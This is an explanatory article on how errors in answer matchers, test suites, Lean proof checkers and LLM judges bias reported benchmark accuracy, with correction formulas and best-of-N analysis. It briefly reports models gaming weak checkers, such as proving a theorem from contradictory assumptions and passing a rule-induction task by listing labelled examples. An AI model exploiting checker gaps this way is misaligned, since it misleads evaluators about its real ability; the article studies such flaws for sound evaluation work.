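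METR also gave the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This is compatible with the audits that found overspecified tests in a large share of tasks, because the audits checked whether the tests could reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one in a small sample of actual attempts. An attempt that fails an unfair test can also be wrong for other reasons. In addition, OpenAI's audit covered only hard tasks. With 27 issues, the 95% interval for METR's figure runs from about 1% to 18%, so the true share could be several times higher than the share in the sample.

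## Proof checkers, and why each kind of checker errs in its own direction

Unlike a test suite, a proof can cover every input. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or model writes a formal statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

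### What an accepted proof establishes

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking. At the first, meant for everyday use, a mark in the editor shows that the kernel has accepted the proof. The mark also appears when the proof relies on an unfinished result elsewhere, because Lean treats the gap as an axiom. At the second level, the user lists the axioms behind the theorem, which exposes such gaps. The third level replays the stored proofs through the kernel, in case some code added a theorem that the kernel never checked.

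The strictest level is for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, and the manual puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs at this level. A trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file. A tool called comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly that theorem, uses only permitted axioms and passes the checks of several independently written kernels.

Even this assumes that the trusted file states the right theorem and that the checking software works. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports a kernel bug, since fixed, that let a malicious program prove any statement even under comparator. An earlier bug affected published results. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed only because an old version of Lean reported success for theorems that had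 never reached the kernel.

### Faults in formal statements

Errors in the statements are much more common than errors in the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks with automated checks for typical translation errors. Lean gives every arithmetic operation a result, so 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and any number divided by 0 is 0. This means a formula that looks right can have an unintended meaning. The checks produced 4,833 findings and could prove the fault in 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem, contradictory assumptions, or an axiom that a solver could simply cite.

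Neither number is an error rate. The audit covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks and counted shared problems once per version. Half of the 398 proven faults are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Most of the other findings are only warnings, although the researchers labelled 55 of the ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 were real.

The checks also miss many faults, because they don't compare the formal statement with the original wording. On an early Lean 4 version of miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems, the checks proved 13 faults in 488 problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that human reviewers found errors in about 40% of miniF2F's formal statements, and that most of the problems were simpler than intended. A language model can compare the two texts, but it raises many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the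 faults, but only 30% of its reports were right.

Some faults make a theorem too easy to prove. CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, once included a problem about an infinite sequence of letters whose shortest repeating period is N. To express "shortest", the formal version included the assumption that no whole number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and it counts as a period because every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0 places, so the assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, and a model used this one to prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

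Other faults make a theorem impossible to prove. One problem in the benchmark FormalMath defines M as the numbers a² + 1 and N as the numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b, and asks how the two sets are related. N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, and M contains the same numbers except 1, so M is a proper subset of N. The formal version uses natural numbers, so Lean evaluates b² − 4b as 0 when b is 4 or less. N then starts with 5, 10 and 17, and the theorem is false because 2 is in M but no longer in N.

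Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured both effects. They corrected 20 unprovable statements and ran two small models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on both versions. Neither model solved any of the original versions, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing the weakened statements in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, lowered the pass rates. Twenty problems are too few to estimate the effect on a whole benchmark. But because the two kinds of fault partly cancel, a benchmark with many faults can still produce a plausible score.

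Even experts can misjudge whether a formal statement is faulty. One of the audit's examples is a ProofNet exercise about linear maps on a finite-dimensional space, whose Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the theorem needs that condition, but it holds in every vector space because every subspace has a complement. The Lean version is therefore more general than the exercise, but still true.

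### Proofs as a check on code

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should include tasks that demand proofs, because adding tests always leaves some inputs unchecked. Each task would have a formal specification of what the program must do on every input. The model would submit a program and a proof that it meets the specification.

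In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote one program for every task in two Lean benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. When a program passed the tests, the model that wrote it had 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 more to prove that it fails on some input.

| Outcome | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
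| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, nothing proved | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Failed to type-check | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |

The second row weakens the argument, because it contains no program that the tests wrongly accepted. The models may have missed some counterexamples, but Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. If all of them are, a grader that required a proof would have accepted only 29 of Opus 4.6's 142 correct programs on Verina, a true positive rate of 20%, and 1 of its 60 correct programs on VeriBench. The experiment is therefore better evidence that requiring proofs can cause false negatives than that tests let through false positives. Amrollahi and colleagues reply that users have no machine-checked reason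 to trust an unproved program, even if it is correct.

The six SWE-bench case studies are stronger evidence against tests, because in each the project's tests had missed a real bug. In one, a sympy function was meant to return the derangements of a list, the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. It compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, so it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement of [1, 0]. The specification requires every candidate the function accepts to differ from the original list at every position. Lean shows that the old code violates this specification and the repaired code meets it.

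A test with an unsorted list would also have caught this bug, but someone would have had to think of writing it. A function that rejects every candidate would satisfy the specification, a gap that Amrollahi and colleagues left deliberately. They chose the six cases for clarity from about twenty attempts. Their proofs are about Lean versions of the code, which may not match the Python in every respect.

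Proofs require someone to write and review every specification, and the usual objection is that this takes too much work. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a benchmark needs each specification written only once, however many models it evaluates. Their six formalizations had a median length of 28 lines, and they consider a leaderboard with 100 specifications practical even if people write them all by hand.

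Each response also needs its own proof, and models have become much better at finding them. *VeriBase* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced both code and proof for 66.7% of Verina's 81 advanced tasks, and for 80.2% with a library of general theorems. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 proof tasks set in whole code repositories. Results still depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved all 100 tasks with one agent program and 67 with another. Failure to find a proof is therefore still weak evidence that the code is wrong.

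Large projects remain difficult. *SeVerus* (2026) gave three agents up to $5 per attempt to rebuild proofs about Rust programs. Two rebuilt the entire proof for each of three small projects. On a project with 655 lemmas (intermediate results), all three succeeded only when they received almost the whole proof.

A proof also covers only the code and properties in its statement. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes two bugs found by running lean-zip, a file-compression program with Lean proofs, on automatically generated inputs. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, and the other let a crafted file disable the program's archive parser. Both were outside the scope of the proofs, so tests remain useful even for proved software.

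### One problem, three checkers

Suppose the task is to count the integers from 1 to n that are divisible by 3 or 5. Adding the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5 counts the multiples of 15 twice, so the correct formula subtracts them once:

count(n) = ⌊n/3⌋ + ⌊n/5⌋ − ⌊n/15⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The table compares this formula with three wrong methods.

| Method | n = 14 | n = 15 | n = 1,000 |
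|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 6 | 7 | 467 |
| Forgets to subtract the overlap | 6 | 8 | 533 |
| Takes 7/15 of n and rounds to the nearest integer | 7 | 7 | 467 |
| Counts multiples of 3 *and* 5 | 0 | 1 | 66 |

An answer key for n = 1,000 contains only the number 467. A matcher using this key catches the missing subtraction but accepts the rounding method, which happens to give the right answer for that n. If whoever wrote the key had read "up to 1,000" as excluding 1,000, the key would be 466, and the matcher would reject every correct answer.

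A test suite that covers every n below 15 has the opposite strengths. It catches the rounding method, which fails at n = 14, but accepts the program that doesn't correct for the overlap, because the first multiple of both 3 and 5 is 15. Adding a test at n = 15 would expose that bug. The suite could also reject a correct program, for example by requiring a particular error message for negative n that the task doesn't specify.

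For the proof checker, someone has to translate the problem into Lean. Suppose they write this:

```lean
theorem count (n : ℕ) :
    ((Finset.Icc 1 n).filter (fun k => 3 ∣ k ∧ 5 ∣ k)).card = n / 15
```

The symbol `∧` means "and", so the theorem is about numbers divisible by both 3 and 5. The theorem is true for every n, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it, but it gives 66 for n = 1,000. The intended theorem needs `∨`, meaning "or", and the formula above on the right-hand side.

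A different mistake would make the theorem unprovable. If the translator writes the correct formula but replaces `Finset.Icc 1 n`, the integers from 1 to n, with `Finset.range (n + 1)`, the integers from 0 to n, the count also includes 0. Since 0 is divisible by every positive integer, the count is always one too high, and the theorem is false for every n.

| | Answer matching | Tests | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
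| What it checks | The final answer equals the reference | The program behaves as expected on chosen inputs | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
| What it assumes | The key is right, and a right answer is enough | The inputs expose the likely bugs, and the task implies the expected outputs | The statement matches the problem, and the checking software is sound |
| Typical false positive | A lucky guess or a flawed method | A program that fails on an untested input | A proof of a weaker, different or contradictory statement |
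| Typical false negative | A right answer in an unexpected form | A valid program that lacks an unstated detail | A correct solution whose proof nobody found, or an unprovable statement |
| Who can introduce the error | The author of the key or the matcher | The author of the tests or the reference solution | The translator or, rarely, the developers of the checker |

### What decides the direction of the errors

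In most audits, answer matchers err by rejecting correct answers, and test suites err by accepting incorrect code. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of error depends on what the checker tests and who built it, rather than on its type.

Checkers that test a proxy support the first half of this claim. In one benchmark that the survey covers, a model has to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The checker applies a fixed rule, like a matcher, but it tests only whether the labels are correct, so a model can pass by listing the examples with their labels. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. *Veritas* (2026) describes a similar gap in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. On 23 airline tasks, the official check only compares the final database with a reference that makes no changes, so an agent that does nothing gets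 full marks.

Language models used as judges also err in both directions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The scoring model AceMath-7B-RM, tested on different data, accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

The evidence on whether it matters who wrote the check is more mixed. Rajan had a model write tests to repair weak suites, and those tests mostly rejected the original fix. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents, and these also failed mainly by rejecting correct work. But their average true positive rate was 79.2% on tasks about an agent's tool calls and only 27.7% on tasks about the final state of its environment. The same models wrote both sets of checks, so authorship can't explain the difference, though the two groups of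 tasks came from different benchmarks, which may explain part of it.

Other model-written checks had few errors in either direction. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one assumption at a time from undergraduate theorems and asked models for a counterexample to each resulting claim. For each claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python checker that tests whether the proposed example satisfies the remaining assumptions and violates the conclusion.

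One of the researchers independently judged 177 of the checkers' decisions and agreed with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections, or 97.7% overall. The reported "false-accept rate" of 2.0% is the share of accepted examples that were wrong, not the false positive rate f. In one of the wrong rejections, the claim was still true without the removed assumption. The model correctly answered that no counterexample exists, but the checker could accept only a counterexample. Zouak and colleagues trace none of the four errors to a faulty checker. That is hard to reconcile with one of the wrong acceptances, because the checker was supposed to test whether the example violated the conclusion, and the example did not.

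These checkers had an easier task than Rajan's repair tests, because a single example can disprove a general claim and the checker has to examine only that example. Zouak and colleagues also filtered the candidate claims, keeping only 4,707 of 18,262. What a checker has to examine and how carefully someone screens the result therefore seem to matter more than whether a model wrote the checker.

Like test suites, other checkers can be incomplete or overspecified. The label-only rule, for example, wrongly accepts some responses because it requires less than the task does. The direction of a checker's errors depends partly on who wrote it, since some authors tend to leave requirements out, while others, such as a model that guesses at undocumented behaviour, may add them.

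Some of the apparent pattern also comes from how researchers look for errors. Running new tests on a patch known to be correct can reveal only wrong rejections, and searching for incorrect patches that pass the tests can reveal only wrong acceptances.

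## How checker errors change a reported accuracy

When a benchmark takes one response per problem, the checker lowers the score each time it rejects a correct answer and raises it each time it accepts a wrong one. If the error rates are known, the combined effect is easy to calculate. Comparing two methods is harder, because the error rates depend on how a model writes its answers and can therefore differ between the methods.

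### From true accuracy to reported score

Let A be a model's true accuracy, the share of its responses that are correct. The checker accepts a share t of those and a share f of the rest, so the reported score is

S = t·A + f·(1 − A)

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems, and a matcher accepts 86% of correct responses and 1% of wrong ones. The reported accuracy is then S = 0.86 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.52. Wrong rejections, mostly of answers in unexpected notation, lower it by 8.4 points, and wrong acceptances raise it by 0.4 points.

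Rearranging the formula gives S = f + (t − f)·A. The reported score therefore ranges from f, for a model that solves nothing, to t, for one that solves everything. In this example t − f is 0.85, so a true difference of 10 points between two models shrinks to a reported difference of 8.5. The earlier example of a benchmark with 5% wrong answer keys has t = 0.95 and f = 0.

The same checker can overstate a weak model's accuracy and understate a strong one's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes sign when the true accuracy A equals f/(f + 1 − t). In its example, a judge accepts 90% of correct responses (t) and 30% of wrong ones (f), which puts the crossover at 75%. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would score 54%, and one with 95% would score 87%. The crossover for the matcher above is below 7%, so it understates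 the accuracy of nearly every model.

### Gains that come from the checker

Suppose a new prompt specifies a standard format for the final answer. The model solves no more problems than before, but the matcher now recognises 96% of its correct answers.

| Method | True accuracy | t | f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60% | 86% | 1% | 52.0% |
| New prompt, answers easier to parse | 60% | 96% | 1% | 58.0% |
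| Better method, answers harder to parse | 64% | 80% | 1% | 51.6% |

The new prompt appears to add six points. The method in the last row solves more problems than either prompt but gets the lowest score.

A comparison is fair only if both methods face the same error rates. In general, the difference between two scores is

S₂ − S₁ = (t₁ − f₁)(A₂ − A₁) + (t₂ − t₁)·A₂ + (f₂ − f₁)(1 − A₂)

Only the first term reflects a change in accuracy. Running the same program on both sets of responses doesn't make the other two terms zero, because t and f depend on the responses as well as the program. A method that makes responses longer may cause more of them to reach the length limit before they state an answer. A method that favours decimals over fractions changes how often a text comparison succeeds. Adding more problems narrows the error bars but doesn't remove the bias from these two terms.

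### Identical outputs, different scores

The clearest evidence that checkers affect reported accuracy comes from grading the same stored model outputs in different ways. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.4%, requiring a number after a "####" marker gave 87.9%, and a looser search for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

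*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a post on a personal research page, separates the effect of answer extraction from the effect of answer comparison. The prompt asked for a last line of the form "Answer: X", but the Qwen3 models had learned to box their final answers and often did so without adding that line. The post compares three scorers on MATH-500, with eight responses per problem. It also applies them after training with CRISP, which shortens the model's reasoning.

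| Scorer | 8B, original | 8B, after CRISP | 14B, original | 14B, after CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, text comparison | 18.55% | 84.97% | 35.05% | 84.17% |
| "Answer:" line or box, text comparison | 78.15% | 85.70% | 71.73% | 84.55% |
| Math-Verify, symbolic comparison | 96.35% | 93.00% | 94.53% | 91.00% |

For the original 8B model on MATH-500, reading the boxed answer adds 59.6 points to accuracy, and using Math-Verify adds another 18.2. On two years of AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, reading the boxed answer adds 62 to 75 points, but Math-Verify adds only 1 to 3. This supports the post's explanation that Math-Verify's gain on MATH-500 comes mostly from accepting correct answers written in equivalent notation.

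The highest score may not be the most accurate. One recovered answer is x² − 2x + 1 for the reference (x − 1)², which would be wrong if the problem asked for a factorisation.

The measured effect of CRISP on the 8B model ranges from a gain of 66 points to a loss of 3, depending on the scorer. After training, the model writes plainer notation, which the text comparison handles better. It also more often gives only the requested "Answer:" line, and Math-Verify's default extraction misses many such lines when the answer is a word, a letter or a set. A fourth scorer that also reads these lines adds 3.2 points to the trained 8B model's score, 5.5 to the trained 14B model's and at most 0.7 to the original models' scores. With that scorer, training lowers the 8B model's accuracy by less than a point and raises the 14B model's by one to two points instead of lowering it by 3.5. The post recommends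 using the same scorer for both models in a comparison, but its results show that this is necessary but not sufficient, because a scorer can miss more correct answers from one model than from the other.

Other evaluations show smaller effects of the same kind. *Tulu 3* found that models often ignored the answer format in the prompt's examples, and that trying three ways of extracting the answer instead of one raised MATH scores by up to 10 points. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning. For Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, with 20 attempts per problem, the difference between the two was 10.8 points under the standard grader and 0.8 under Math-Verify.

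### How much of a training gain is format

Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards a model for putting its answers where the checker reads them. If the model does the same on other subjects, its scores there can rise without any improvement in its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, using four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Each pair was a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. In one example, the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model ends with a boxed B. A program that reads only boxes credits only the second answer.

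Lyu scored the stored outputs with extractors copied from public code and with a new extractor that reads a stated answer in either place. The average gain from training was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the new one, so 82% of the reported gain came from a change in format. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the full responses.

The size of the effect depends strongly on the extractor. For one pair of models on 500 ARC-Challenge science questions, the same outputs produced these gains:

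| Where the extractor looks | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | +30.6 points |
| In the box or an explicit statement (Lyu's extractor) | +9.8 points |
| In the box, then for letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 point |
| Only on a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Even the 9.8 points are too high, because Lyu's extractor missed some answers that the base model wrote on their own line. The 82% is also specific to these models and prompts. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, the format share was 2%, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%. That base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked, so training could do little to improve its formatting.

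The rate at which a model boxes its answers is a useful warning sign but can't replace rescoring. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of MATH responses with a boxed answer from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. More frequent boxing accounts for 95% of the 34.8-point gain in reported accuracy. But the researchers did not regrade the unboxed responses, some of which may have been wrong or unfinished, so the share due to formatting alone could be much smaller.

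*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports a trained model's gain on MATH under two scoring rules. The base model had boxed no answer on 668 of the 4,499 problems, and these problems contributed 2.75 points to the gain when the scorer read only boxed answers. When it also read answers stated in the text, their contribution fell to 1.49 points, so a little under half of the original contribution came from formatting.

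### Majority voting meets the problem twice

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several responses to a problem and submits the most frequent answer. This doesn't require a reference answer, but counting the votes requires matching equivalent answers. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which should count as votes for one answer. Equivalence errors can therefore occur when the system groups the votes and again when a grader compares the chosen answer with the reference.

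Suppose the reference is `\frac{1}{2}` and the system samples nine responses. It groups them by comparing text, and the grader also compares text.

| Votes | Winner | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for `1/2`, 2 for `0.5`, 4 for `2` | `2` | Grouping splits the five correct votes |
| 2 for `1/2`, 4 for `0.5`, 3 for `2` | `0.5` | The grader rejects a correct winner |

A better grader would fix the second case but not the first, because there the system has already submitted a wrong answer. Grouping answers too loosely causes the opposite error, because it can merge different wrong answers into a winning majority.

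In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) found a case in which four correct responses gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5, and the grouping rule counted these as two different answers. They also measured the accuracy of nine-vote majorities on MATH-500 under three grouping rules, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Oat-Zero, a version of that model trained with reinforcement learning.

| Grouping rule | Base model | Oat-Zero | Difference |
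|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the last boxed answer | 37.36% | 78.41% | 41.05 points |
| Math-Verify's parsed answers | 54.92% | 78.53% | 23.61 points |
| All correct answers merged, using the reference | 55.76% | 78.57% | 22.81 points |

The last rule serves only as a reference point for the others, since a real voting system doesn't know which answers are correct. Under Math-Verify, splitting equivalent answers lowered the base model's score by less than a point. The box rule lowered it much more, mainly because 36.5% of the base model's responses had no usable box and the rule counted them all as votes for one wrong answer. Only 1.3% of Oat-Zero's responses lacked a usable box, so the box rule nearly doubled the apparent benefit of training.

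The treatment of missing answers can change accuracy even more. On a sarcasm-detection task, Vicuna-13B's voting accuracy was 68.3% when responses without a valid answer were left out of the vote and 19.2% when they were all counted as votes for the same wrong answer. On two harder science benchmarks, where invalid responses were rare, the same choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

Symbolic comparison adds less when the matcher is already tuned to a particular model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) introduced Google's Minerva models, whose developers inspected reference answers and model outputs by hand before writing their normalisation rules. Adding SymPy then raised accuracy on MATH by only 0.8 to 1.2 points, with or without majority voting.

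### Recovering the true accuracy

If an evaluator knows t and f, the score formula can be solved for A:

A = (S − f)/(t − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example, the old prompt gives (0.52 − 0.01)/(0.86 − 0.01) = 0.60. The new prompt gives (0.58 − 0.01)/(0.96 − 0.01), which is also 0.60, so the apparent gain disappears. The correction adjusts only the overall accuracy and doesn't identify which responses the checker misjudged.

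The correction also requires values of t and f from the prompt being scored. If the evaluator reused the old prompt's values for the new one, the new prompt's corrected accuracy would be 0.57/0.85, or 67%, and the false gain would grow from six points to seven.

Dividing by t − f magnifies every error in the numerator. The table shows four checkers applied to a model with a true accuracy of 60%. In each case, the measured score is two points too high by chance, about one standard error for a benchmark of 600 problems.

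| t | f | t − f | Expected score | Corrected accuracy if the score is 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1% | 0.85 | 52% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 66% | 63.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 52% | 70.0% |
| 55% | 50% | 0.05 | 53% | 100.0% |

The first and third checkers produce the same score, but only the first allows a useful correction. When t equals f, every model gets the same expected score, so no correction is possible.

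Lee and colleagues apply the estimator to LLM judges and provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in t and f. Suppose people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ wrong responses to measure the two rates, and the benchmark has n problems. Leaving out a small-sample adjustment, the standard error is

SE(A) = √[S(1 − S)/n + A²·t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − A)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)

With 500 problems and 100 labelled responses of each kind, the running example gives a 95% interval of 60% ± 7.1 points. The usual interval around the raw score is narrower, at 52% ± 4.4 points, but it excludes the true value.

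If the people who labelled those 200 responses had instead graded a random 200 of the model's responses, they could have estimated its accuracy to within ± 6.8 points without a checker. The correction becomes worthwhile when the checker can grade many more responses than people can. With an unlimited number of problems, the corrected interval would shrink to ± 4.9 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between model responses, and found that none was accurate enough to beat direct human labelling. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

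The correction fails in some published applications. A corrected value falls below zero whenever the score is below f, and exceeds 100% whenever the score is above t. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values exceeded 100%, and for 28 of them the whole confidence interval did. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain so many impossible values, which suggests that the measured rates did not apply to the judgements being corrected. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), f for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no formula can recover the defect rate from a count of zero in such a case.

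### Why error rates may not transfer between models

Lee and colleagues show that, unlike methods based on precision, the estimator works even if the labelled set and the benchmark have different accuracies, because t and f don't depend on the mix of right and wrong responses. But t and f must still be the same in both sets. They can differ if the responses come from different models, since one model may use different notation or make errors that are harder to notice. In Iyengar's estimates for HumanEval's tests, for example, f was much higher for a strong model than for a weak one.

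Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when an evaluator ignores such differences. The judge, Mistral Large, graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. In mathematics, t − f was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. In biology, it was 0.09 and 0.38, respectively. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

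| Method | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Using the same t and f for both models made the comparison worse in both subjects. The f cancels, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by t − f, which can enlarge a difference but never reverse its sign. In biology, dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by Qwen's t − f of 0.38 gives about −33. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but Gemma's t − f was so close to zero that the interval was too wide to be useful.

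PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from a model's accuracy on human-labelled responses. It then adjusts that figure by a fraction of the difference between the judge's scores on the benchmark and on the labelled set. The fraction shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge has little influence on the result. PPI++ gave the best estimates in both subjects, although its interval for biology missed the true value. It requires human labels for each model, which is the main work that sharing the judge's error rates between models would avoid.

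Fiedler recommends measuring t − f separately for each model before relying on a correction. A clear difference between the models rules out shared rates, but shared rates can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead although the two models were almost equal.

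## Choosing among many samples with an imperfect verifier

A verifier's errors affect only the score when a system gives one response per problem, but when the verifier picks from many responses, they also affect which answer the user gets. Each extra sample makes it more likely that the model produces a right answer, but also that the verifier accepts a wrong one.

### The selection formula

Suppose a system draws N responses to a problem and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. The model solves the problem with probability p on each draw, and the verifier accepts a share t of correct responses and a share f of wrong ones. For a single draw, let

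a = t·p (the probability that it is correct and accepted)

s = t·p + f·(1 − p) (the probability that it is accepted)

If the draws are independent, the verifier accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever accepted response the system submits, it is correct with probability a/s. Iyengar proves that the chance of success is the product of the two:

success = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

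Drawing more samples brings the second factor close to 1 but does not change a/s, the verifier's precision on the problem, so success cannot rise above that precision. The table uses a solve rate of 20% and a verifier that accepts every correct response and 5% of wrong ones.

| Samples | Coverage | Verifier accepts at least one | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 74.6% | 62.2% |
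| 10 | 89.3% | 93.6% | 78.0% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 83.3% |

Out of 100 samples, about 20 are correct and 80 are wrong. The verifier accepts all 20 correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones, so one in six accepted samples is wrong, no matter how many the system draws.

Iyengar shows that false positives lower success by at most N times f, so they do little damage when there are few samples. A trial with two or three samples per problem can therefore make a verifier that accepts wrong answers look harmless.

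The effect of false negatives depends on f. If f is zero, rejecting half of the correct responses roughly doubles the number of samples needed, but success still approaches 100%. If f is above zero, rejecting half also lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f would (here from 83% to 71%), because precision depends on the ratio of t to f.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) found a similar asymmetry when many problems share one budget of attempts and each problem leaves the pool once the verifier accepts a response. Using a related model's past results to decide which problem to try next raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Bae then added verifier errors on four hard sets, where 1% to 9% of attempts succeed. Rejecting 20% of correct responses hardly reduced the gain. Accepting 2% of wrong ones cut it by about 40%, and accepting 5% almost eliminated it, because a problem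 gets no more attempts once the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

With a single attempt, the formula reduces to t·p, so a verifier can't raise the solve rate and lowers it whenever it rejects a correct answer. Iyengar measured this loss with a language model that judged software patches for SWE-bench Verified. One unfiltered attempt solved 32.5% of the issues, but submitting the patch only if the judge scored it at least 0.5 lowered the figure to 25.1%, which means the judge accepted about 77% of the correct patches. Filtering a single attempt can still make sense if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch, since it raises the share of submitted patches that are correct. To maximize the solve rate, Iyengar's method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

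### Why the selector must not also be the grader

In the example with 20 samples, true success is 83.0%. If an evaluator grades the submitted responses with the verifier that selected them, the reported score is 99.6%, because every response that passed the first time passes again. The score then measures only how often the model produces something the verifier accepts.

A second checker helps to the extent that it catches the first one's mistakes. Let g be the share of wrongly selected responses that the grader also accepts, and assume the grader accepts all correct ones. Then

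reported score = true success + g · (share with an accepted response − true success)

If the grader accepts 5% of wrong responses and its errors are unrelated to the selector's, the reported score is 83.8%, close to the true one. If the two checkers share half of their blind spots and g is 50%, the reported score is 91.3%. Two test suites can come from different files and still omit the same edge case, so the accuracy of the reported score depends on the grader's error rate on the responses that passed the selector, not on its overall error rate.

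In one of the best-known results on repeated sampling, Brown and colleagues reported that the share of issues DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. An issue counted as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the project's tests, so the same tests both selected the patch and graded it. If an issue is far beyond the model but its tests accept 1% of wrong patches, the chance that at least one of 250 wrong patches passes is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. The 56% figure therefore doesn't distinguish issues the model solved from issues where only wrong patches passed. This doesn't mean that most of the 56% is false, because tests vary from issue to issue and many accept no wrong patches.

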